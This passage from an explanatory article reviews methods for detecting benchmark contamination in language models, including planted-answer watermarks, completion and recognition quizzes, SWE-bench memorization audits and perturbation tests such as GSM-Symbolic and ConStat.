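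The method also works for open-ended questions if the author plants a particular opening sentence instead of a letter. The results were less consistent, with four models matching all eight openings but Llama 2 matching only four. The same formula gives Llama 2's result a chance rate of about 0.5%, but the paper's table lists 5.02%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

The low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that the test will detect most contaminated models. These experiments used fine-tuning, which leaves stronger traces than pretraining. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that detection depends on whether the model learns the planted pattern. A model trained on the questions without the answer key couldn't learn that pattern.

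A strong match can also exaggerate how much the model memorized. In a demonstration with a single phrase, one pass of fine-tuning raised Llama 2's rate of giving the planted answer from 9.2% to 97.5%. In a separate run on the original questions, without any planted ones, one pass raised its accuracy only from 16.1% to 47.5%. The model could learn one rule for all the planted questions but had to learn a separate answer for each ordinary question. DyePack can therefore detect training on the answer key, but its match rate is a poor estimate of how much that training inflated the benchmark score.

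The planted questions have to be left out of the official score. In these experiments they made up a tenth of the file. A model that answered every question correctly would match the listed letter on only about a tenth of the planted questions, so it would score about 91% on the file as released.

### Planning ahead

Authors have to add all these markers before release. Reissuing an old benchmark with a watermark would not mark the copies already online.

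Even a new benchmark's markers can be lost when its questions are copied. Someone who posts a single question on a forum will probably leave out the canary. A word-for-word copy keeps the watermark, but one question contains too few tokens to test, and a thorough rewording can remove the watermark. A planted DyePack question is useful only if its false answer is copied with it.

A canary string has to be public so that developers can filter by it, but that also leads other people to quote it. A watermark key or a list of planted questions should stay private, because a developer who had it could use it to find and remove the marker.

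AgentFairBench uses the same canary string in its public repository and on every item of an unpublished question set. According to the paper, if a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the repository, the private questions must have leaked. But outsiders can rarely establish what a developer had access to, and the string could also have come from a page that quoted it. A separate, unpublished canary for the private questions would make a leak much easier to recognize.

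## Getting a model to recall test items

Most published benchmarks contain no planted marker, but many of their items include details that are nearly as hard to guess, such as the numbers in a maths problem or the name a programmer chose for a new parameter. A tester can leave such a detail out of the prompt and ask the model for it. If the model answers correctly and could not have worked the detail out, it must have been exposed to it before, most likely in training.

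Asking a model to recall test items requires only text output, so it works on any model that people can query. However, it can be hard to tell whether a correct completion comes from memory or skill. For example, a model can continue "Express your answer as a common" with "fraction" just by knowing how maths problems tend to end. The more convincing studies therefore run the same test on items the model is unlikely to have seen, to measure how often it guesses correctly.

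### Completing an item or filling a gap

The simplest test is to give the model the start of an item and ask it for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* describes a version in which the model receives the first 40% to 70% of an item and GPT-4 judges whether the model's completion matches the original exactly or nearly.

Another probe hides part of a test item, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, and asks the model to fill it in. Hiding a wrong option makes a better test than hiding the right one. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, a model can supply Canberra from general knowledge, but general knowledge is not enough to determine whether the missing wrong option is Perth or Brisbane. A model could still guess correctly by chance because few cities are plausible, so the tester needs many questions.

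Completion probes can miss almost all of the test items a model was trained on. Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were too new to be in the models' original training data. When asked to complete 100 of those items, neither model completed more than one per dataset. Reproducing a text is harder than recognizing it, and some developers add filters that stop a model from reciting copyrighted material.

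### The Data Contamination Quiz

Golchin and Surdeanu ask the model only to recognize the original test item. GPT-4 rewrites each item several times, replacing some words with synonyms but keeping the meaning and sentence structure. The model then tries to pick the original from five options: the original and three rewordings, labeled A to D, and option E for none of them. Because the model answers with a single letter, the test also gets past filters on copyrighted text.

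Models tend to favour some positions over others whatever the options contain. To measure this, Golchin and Surdeanu first give the model a quiz in which all four texts are rewordings. On 100 items from AG News, a collection of news stories, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and E 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. If the originals had been in position A, this bias would have made GPT-4 seem to recognize many of them.

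The real quiz puts the originals only in positions that the model chose less than a fifth of the time, which here were B, C and D. GPT-4 picked 88 of the 100 originals when they were in position B, 80 in C and 75 in D. The highest figure, 88%, is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model picked the original, and pₑ is how often it picked the same position in the first quiz. For one of the fine-tuned models, pₒ was 0.87 and pₑ was 0.08, which gives a lower estimate of 0.86. For GPT-4 on AG News, pₑ was zero, so both estimates are 0.88.

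The quiz did much better than completion on the fine-tuned models. Its upper estimates were 70% to 87% for models that had seen all 100 items, 47% to 49% for those that had seen half, and 2% to 5% for those that had seen none.

The estimates near 50% are less accurate than they look. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 recognized 35 of the 50 items it had seen, but it also picked the original wording of 13 of the 50 it had not seen. The estimate came out near 50% because the 15 misses and 13 false alarms almost cancelled out. It isn't clear why the false-alarm rate was so much higher here than in the quiz with no seen items. These errors are a reason to hesitate before using the quiz to identify individual contaminated items, although Golchin and Surdeanu present it as a way to do so.

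On public benchmarks, the quiz gives very high estimates for GPT-4. The upper estimate was 95% on summaries from XSum, where completion found 7%, and 57% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where OpenAI's own search of the training data had found about 25%. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the HumanEval difference to the limits of OpenAI's search, which looked for matching runs of 50 characters, and argue that their design avoids overestimates. But taking the highest score from several positions tends to raise the estimate. The model may also choose the original because it reads better than versions full of substituted synonyms, and the first quiz cannot detect that preference because it leaves the original out.

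### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Completion works better when a model has memorized a benchmark heavily. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of problems from several maths benchmarks and counted how often they produced the remaining 40% exactly. They compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is of similar size. These are the percentages of exact completions:

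| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so they are clean comparison sets. Skill at predicting how maths problems continue would have helped the models there too, but they produced no exact completions. The contrast between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME is especially useful because both come from the same competition, though each has only 30 problems.

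Prompt length matters because the last fifth of a problem is often a stock instruction that a model can guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, all three models completed 4% or 5% of LiveMathBench problems exactly, and between 10% and 17% of AIME 2025 problems, which is roughly what guessing can achieve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 65.8% on MATH-500 is far too high to be guesswork.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 questions, but weaker evidence that it had memorized the answers. In one example, it may have recalled the question but not the answer. The prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and Qwen supplied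 the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then worked through to the correct answer, 7.

Wu and colleagues give another argument that Qwen had memorized the answers too. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when it rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result and found that the same training barely improved Llama's score or lowered it. They then built a new benchmark of randomly generated arithmetic, on which Qwen improved reliably only when the rewards were correct.

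Their explanation depends on a cap in the training algorithm, which here keeps each update from moving a token's probability more than 20% from its old value. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push equally in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the cap never limits increases, and random rewards tend to strengthen the token. If memorized answers already have high probabilities, training on random rewards will make the model more likely to produce them.

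However, a model that is good at a problem can give the right answer a high probability without having memorized that answer. The new benchmark is a poor match for MATH-500, since its problems are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from Qwen learning the answer format. The random-reward results are consistent with memorization, but they don't rule out skill, although Wu and colleagues claim they do. The completion results are better evidence of contamination.

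### The SWE-Bench Illusion

For programming tasks, it is harder to tell what a model could get right through skill alone, without memorization. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 public Python repositories. In each task, the model reads a problem report, called an issue, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the repository's name and the issue's text, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing.

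A model could guess a file's name from general experience, so Liang and colleagues tried the same thing on other issues. One set came from the rest of SWE-bench. Another contained newer issues from the same repositories, and a third came from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. The table gives the percentage of correct files, leaving out issues whose text contained a file path or an import statement:

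| Source of the issues | Average of ten models | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 58.5 | 70 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 56.8 | 63 |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 39.0 | 50 |
| Other popular repositories | 37.4 | 47 |

The last row shows how well a model can do without help from the benchmark, so a correct file name is only weak evidence that the model memorized a particular task. The roughly 20-point difference between old and newer issues is more informative.

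Liang and colleagues attribute part of the models' success to a bias towards the repositories in SWE-bench. If this bias had a large effect, the models should have done clearly better on newer issues from those repositories than on issues from other projects, but they scored only 1.6 points higher on average. That gap may understate the effect, because knowledge of a repository can go out of date as files move. The simplest explanation for the models' success is that their training data included many of the old issues together with their fixes, either from a copy of the benchmark or from GitHub.

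In a second probe, the models received the file with the relevant functions removed and had to rewrite those functions from the issue and the functions' names. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the real code. The share fell to 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other repositories. Much of a function usually predates the fix, so a model could have learned the matching sequences from any copy of the repository made before the fix.

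Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether the output was closer to the fixed function or to the faulty one. The Claude models' output was closer to the fixed version on SWE-bench Verified, while most models' output was closer to the faulty version on newer issues. This is better evidence that the models had been trained on the fixes.

They also gave the models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. Some of these matches may be guesses, because a changed section can be as short as one obvious line and this probe had no comparison set.

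### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and keep 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

One reason was that some tasks were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a programmer could fix the problem properly and still fail the tests.

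The other reason was contamination, which the faulty tasks helped to expose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`. The description doesn't ask for this parameter, so a model would be unlikely to produce its exact name through skill alone. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the statements that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django) and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

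If recall explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Later models have done better. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so it failed only about 22 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, Mythos 5 passed about 60 faulty tasks. Recall is one likely explanation. Mythos 5 may also be better at guessing what maintainers would have done, and OpenAI's engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

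### Using one model to question another

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach after each reply, rewrite the instructions, or write the opening words of the other model's answer.

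After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the transcripts they published, one for each model.

Gemini 3 Flash produced the most convincing transcript. When given the ID of a Django task and asked to recite it, Gemini described the problem, which was that usernames could end with an unwanted line break. It also wrote out the fix with the correct file, line numbers and pattern for valid usernames. A programmer could not have worked this out from the prompt.

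The GPT-5.2 transcript is weaker evidence. As a hint, GPT-5 gave the model part of the task description, which required skipping the database query when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and correctly wrote the two lines that the real fix adds, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for the username in a second location, not after it, so its version would never find a username stored there. An able programmer could have worked out much of this answer from the hint.

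Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from a task in Astropy, an astronomy library. This is clearly recall, but the fix consists of deleting those lines, which were already in Astropy's public code. The prompt had also explained which behaviour the fix removed. Claude could have memorized the lines from an old copy of Astropy without being trained on the fix or the benchmark.

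OpenAI published examples from its audit but didn't report what fraction of the test items was exposed for any model. It also ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, which allows a rough comparison. It found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. That was one reason OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because of faults in the tasks, not because of new evidence of contamination. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers classed 249 as broken. Some tests required details that the prompt left out, while others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

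### Knowing the repository or knowing the benchmark

A model that recalls a SWE-bench fix could have learned it from a copy of the benchmark, the GitHub page where programmers discussed the fix, or the current code and its release notes. The `edit_only` example points to release notes. Even the Gemini transcript doesn't show which source the model learned from, because a SWE-bench task ID consists of the repository's name and the number of the public code change that fixed the issue, both of which are also on GitHub.

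The exact source may not matter much for the score, since a model that knows the fix has an advantage wherever it learned it. Unlike knowing the fix, general familiarity with a repository, such as Grok 4.5 may have had with Cursor's, is a real ability, but it will not help a buyer who wants the model to work on private code.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a more gradual probe on recent models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts split each task description into pieces and revealed them one at a time, starting with the task ID and the broadest points. After each round, they compared the model's output with the hidden fix and tests. For every model, they found some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of the fix's actual code or of the tests on more than 18%.

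The 65% figure includes tasks in which the model named only a relevant file or symbol. The models that Liang and colleagues tested could name the right file for 37% of issues outside SWE-bench, so much of the 65% may reflect familiarity or good guessing. The 18% figure is more meaningful, but it also needs to be compared with results on unseen tasks.

Chen and colleagues also disguised the repositories by renaming files, classes and functions. This alone lowered three models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 7.4 points. A fuller disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score there by 11.2 points, but on 110 tasks created after the model's release, it solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. This suggests that familiar names helped the model on the older tasks. However, the newer tasks were much harder for it, and with only 19 solved, a small effect could easily be missed.

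### Anthropic's screen for memorized solutions

A tester can also look for signs of recall in a model's benchmark solutions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a screen for three versions of SWE-bench. A Claude model compares each solution with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the solution came from memory. It looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic tells it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.

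There is no obviously correct cutoff for these probabilities, so Anthropic recalculated the scores at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, Anthropic dropped every problem for which any attempt by any model received a probability above that, then scored all the models on the same remaining problems.

Without the filter, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, apart from noise where fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

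The GitHub user kmdupr33 objected to this reasoning in *anthropic-error*, which simulates 500 problems. A fictional Opus solves about 80% of them. A fictional Mythos solves the same problems plus about half of those Opus failed, and it solves the extra ones only by memorizing them. These memorized solutions receive higher memorization probabilities, yet Mythos keeps nearly all of its lead when the program plots the scores at each threshold. A lead that survives the filter could therefore still come entirely from memorization.

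The simulation differs from Anthropic's method in one important way. It filters each model by that model's own probabilities. The filter therefore removes memorized problems, which are all hard ones, from Mythos's test, but leaves most of them in Opus's. Anthropic scored every model on the same problems. The table gives the average lead, in percentage points, that the simulation's assumptions imply under each method:

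| Threshold | Separate filters | Same problems for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With Anthropic's method, the false lead nearly disappears as the filter becomes stricter. The objection as coded therefore fails.

A harder objection to answer is that the real auditor may miss many memorized solutions, whereas the simulation assumes they tend to receive higher probabilities. Mythos Preview's lead of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified amounts to about 66 problems. If the filter removed 50 problems and the lead fell to 9.6 points, Mythos Preview would still be ahead by about 43 of the remaining 450. The whole original lead could then be due to memorization if the auditor had caught only about a third of the memorized solutions.

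The auditor could miss memorized solutions because it looks for text that resembles the reference fix. A model that remembers only that the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` could write the rest of the code itself and leave little for the auditor to find. Anthropic does not report testing the auditor on solutions known to come from memory, so its detection rate is unknown. The company's better evidence is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. Anthropic acknowledges that the model probably memorized some of the harder problems, since its score stayed roughly level as the filter loosened while the older models' scores fell.

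### Right answers without the work

A correct answer that does not follow from a model's own reasoning can be a sign that the model memorized it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from an AIME problem. The model had to find a probability, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and add the numerator and denominator. Its working led to 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but it answered 237, which is correct.

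Claude had swapped two of the counts, which did not change the total, and then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which it had already excluded. Without that subtraction, the fraction would have been 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128 and gives 237. Claude might conceivably have done the right calculation without writing it down, but the reworded AIME questions and solutions that Anthropic found in the training data make memorization the more likely explanation. Without such evidence, a mismatch between the written work and the answer is only a reason to look further, because a model's written reasoning does not always fully describe how it reached the answer.

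Anthropic used a related check for BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. Some of the responses without tools were long and worked towards the answer by deduction, so Anthropic also scored the short ones separately, and 15.1% of them were correct. Anthropic suggests this figure as a better upper bound on memorization. It is only a rough guide, because some of these answers could still come from ordinary knowledge of the subject, and the model might have recalled others if Anthropic had asked differently.

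Developers don't publish such checks consistently. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on SWE-bench Verified, but its table of contents lists no contamination section like the one in the Mythos Preview card. It lists blocklists for BrowseComp and for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Anthropic used such a blocklist when testing Mythos Preview to keep the model from finding answers online, which is a separate problem from contamination.

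### Failed recall and leading prompts

A model that refuses to recite a test item, or tries and fails, may still have trained on it. The completion probe recovered at most one in 100 items that Golchin and Surdeanu had deliberately put in the fine-tuning data. Developers can also train a model to decline such requests, which doesn't remove what it learned. A different prompt may then succeed, so OpenAI let GPT-5 keep trying new prompts.

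Persistent questioning can also make a model seem to recall an item it has not memorized. A questioner that knows the answer can give it away without stating any of it. If GPT-5 only indicated whether each reply was getting closer, 15 such responses could in principle distinguish between 32,768 (2¹⁵) possibilities. A judge that looks for leaked text might not notice these hints. Trying many prompts and keeping the best result also makes it more likely that a lucky guess will be mistaken for recall.

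A tester can reduce both problems by fixing the prompts in advance, or by using a questioner that has not seen the answer. The tester can also run the same procedure on new tasks of the same kind, where any success must come from guesses or leaked hints. Only a clearly higher success rate on the benchmark is evidence of exposure.

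## Scores on altered questions and on new ones

In a perturbation test, researchers change a benchmark's questions so that they have different answers but require the same skill, then compare the model's scores on the two versions. They need only the model's answers to do this. A model that memorized an answer without being able to solve the question should fail the changed version, while a model that can solve the original should usually solve the changed version too.

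Ideally, the drop in score equals the inflation. Suppose again that exposure to 20 of 100 items raised a model's score from 60% to 66%. If altering the items removes all of that benefit without making them harder, the model scores 60% on the altered version, and the 6-point drop equals the inflation. In practice, some of the benefit may survive the alteration, which makes the drop too small. The altered items may also be harder, which makes the drop too large.

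### What each alteration keeps constant

| Alteration | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Facts, numbers and answer | Wording |
| New names | Numbers, steps and answer | People, places and objects |
| New numbers | Wording and steps | Numbers and usually the answer |
| Reordered options | Question and options | Letter of the correct option |
| Replaced wrong options | Question and correct answer | The alternatives |
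| Changed image | Question and options | Image and correct answer |
| Added irrelevant text | Numbers, steps and answer | Length and possible distractions |

How well an altered question detects memorization depends largely on whether the correct answer changes. If the question has new numbers, a memorized answer is usually wrong. If it is only reworded, the answer stays the same, so a model that recognizes the question can still answer from memory. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question detects a model that memorized the letter "B", but not one that memorized the text of option B. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition built on hard maths problems, goes further by moving the same mathematical structure to a different subject.

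Testers also have to check the altered questions, because careless rewording can change a question's meaning. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) produced 4,473 altered tests from 100 school maths problems. A reworded problem had to keep its numbers and answer, and its text had to imply everything in the original. A language model then checked that the meaning was the same.

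### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, into templates. If a problem says that Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6, the template replaces the name with a variable and the numbers with x, y and z, so the answer becomes xy − z. The original answer is 30, but with 4 boxes of 15 pencils and 8 given away it is 52.

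The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. These are some of their results, in percent. The last column is for versions that also contain an irrelevant statement:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
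| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers, as one would expect if models had memorized answers. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and the new versions had somewhat more three-digit answers than GSM8K does. The larger answers probably explain little of the drop, since the two models the researchers checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

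The drops are also less certain than they look. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points, but the significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* treats the original score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argues for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix to *GSM-Symbolic* that their results are not significant under those assumptions. A test that compared each problem with its own variants would be more sensitive than one that treats the two sets as unrelated, so the smaller models' drops may still be real, though GPT-4o's score showed almost no drop.

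### Failures that exposure cannot explain

The much larger drops in the last column came from adding statements that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

GPT-4o scored 94.9% on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, but 63.1% on problems that also contained an irrelevant statement. Exposure to GSM8K can't explain the drop, because both sets were new to the model. Either the irrelevant statement interfered with the model's reasoning or the model treated the statement as relevant.

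*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues for the second explanation. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the study. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all did much worse on these. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added statement was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 of the 945 problems. One rejected statement said that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which could reasonably change the total. On the remaining problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

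Ambiguity probably explains much of the effect, but the filter may exaggerate how much. A language model was used to select the clearly irrelevant statements, so the filter may have removed statements that confuse language models, including some that would not confuse a person.

Other alterations make problems harder for reasons that have little to do with memory or maths. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating the words of two problems. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the changes, while average accuracy fell by up to 54% for the open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell because it refused many of the prompts.

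High scores on scrambled problems aren't evidence that a model is uncontaminated either. The model first reconstructs the original problem and can then recall its answer, which scrambling doesn't change.

Golsefid found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and odd layouts well. But when the prompt also contained conflicting instructions, such as a command to disregard the problem, every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level at some level of conflict. These failures matter to anyone who deploys the models, but they are not evidence that the models saw the benchmark questions in training.

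### Subtracting the drop of clean models

Altered items may be harder than the originals. A tester can allow for this by giving both versions to reference models that have not been exposed to the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 85% on 1,000 original items and 80% on the altered versions. If the reference models drop by 4 points on average, difficulty would explain all but 1 point of the model's 5-point drop.

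Suppose the model got 90 items right only in the original version and 40 right only in the altered version. The 5-point drop then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which makes it highly significant. But the one point that the reference models' drop doesn't explain is smaller than one standard error, even before allowing for uncertainty in that drop. A tester who checked only whether the scores differed would have reported strong evidence of contamination when there was almost none.

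Testing only altered versions of problems that the model has already solved creates another false drop in its score. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes tests on variants of problems that a model originally solved. Suppose a clean model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any attempt. It solves about 900, and if the tester alters only those, the model solves about 810 of the new versions. Its score on the chosen problems falls from 100% to 90% because some of the original successes were lucky. Clean reference models will show the same effect if the tester selects each model's problems the same way.

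The altered questions also have to be new to the model. Anyone can download the GSM-Symbolic problems, so later models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends generating variations that have never been public, which is easy with templates. But a model that trained on many variants of one template may have learned the steps for that problem, and testing it with different numbers won't detect this.

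### Changing the image

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, applied the idea in November 2025 to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They set three requirements for a detector:

- Practicality: it works without a clean model for comparison or any knowledge of the training data, and needs only the model's answers.
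- Reliability: it detects contamination from different kinds of fine-tuning.
- Consistency: its signal gets stronger as the model trains on the benchmark more times.

Their method starts by choosing a different answer at random. For a question about a speed limit, the correct answer might change from 35 to 45. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of an image that fits the new answer, and an image generator redraws the picture from this description and the outlines of the original. The question and the options stay the same. People then discard any image that does not give a clear answer. This left 440 of 765 items in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes, and 495 of 1,500 in MMStar, a broader benchmark of questions that require looking at an image.

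To test the method, Park and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the benchmarks. These are the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on MMStar, using a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, in percent:

| Model | Original images | Changed images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
| One pass over the benchmark | 52.5 | 44.2 | −8.3 |
| Two passes | 50.7 | 37.6 | −13.1 |
| Three passes | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |

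The rule flagged any model that did worse on the changed images. It caught every contaminated model in the table and neither clean model, and it worked equally well with ordinary fine-tuning. The contaminated models also did much worse than the clean one on the changed images, presumably because they gave memorized answers that were now wrong.

The clean model gained 31.5 points on the changed MMStar items, so they were much easier than the originals, partly because the generator tends to make the important details larger and clearer. This makes false alarms unlikely, but the rule can also miss a mildly contaminated model, such as one that gained only 10 points. Park and colleagues also relied on clean models to establish that the new items were no harder, so the detector meets the practicality requirement only after someone has done that check.

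The same problem affected another method tested for comparison, which replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. The clean LLaVA model gained 34.1 points, and the contaminated ones gained between 1.0 and 21.0. Because none did worse, the rule missed them all, although comparing their gains with the clean model's would have revealed the difference.

Park and colleagues also mixed RealWorldQA into a much larger training set of 665,000 examples and trained LLaVA on it for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the changed ones, a difference of 8 images out of 440. The rule flagged the model correctly, but the difference alone could easily be chance. The comparison with the clean model, which gained 4.3 points, is stronger evidence. The exposed model scored no higher on the original benchmark than the clean model's 52.1%, so exposure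 did not visibly inflate its score.

### ConStat

Subtracting the average drop of clean models works well only if they are about as capable as the model under test. A model that scores 99% on both versions can't tell a tester how much harder the altered items are for a model that scores 60%. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, therefore estimate a whole curve, which converts any score on a reference benchmark into the score to expect on the original. The estimated inflation is

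δ = S(original) − H(S(reference))

where S is the model's score on each benchmark and H is the curve.

To find H, the tester runs a set of reference models on both benchmarks and sorts the two lists of scores separately. The tester then pairs the lowest score on one list with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. A smooth curve through these pairs gives H. In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. In the earlier example, the curve would convert 80% on the altered items into 84% on the originals, so δ would be 1 point.

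The program then repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of both the models and the questions. The variation in δ gives a confidence bound and a p-value.

The meaning of δ depends on the reference benchmark. With reworded items, δ measures the advantage that disappears when the wording changes. With new questions of the same kind, it also includes any advantage that carries over to rewordings of the old questions. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write both sorts. They also used different benchmarks for the same task as references, which gave the least clear results. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its result on another maths benchmark, MathQA. They attributed this to the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA was set up to require an immediate choice.

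Dekoninck and colleagues validated ConStat by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Phi-2 on half of each benchmark. They used each model's score on the other half, which it had not seen, to measure the true inflation. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98.4% of the contaminated models, and its inflation estimates closely followed the true values (r² = 0.94). It missed one model, whose inflation was about 5 points. With reworded questions as the reference, it detected 89.1% of the models that had trained on the original wording.

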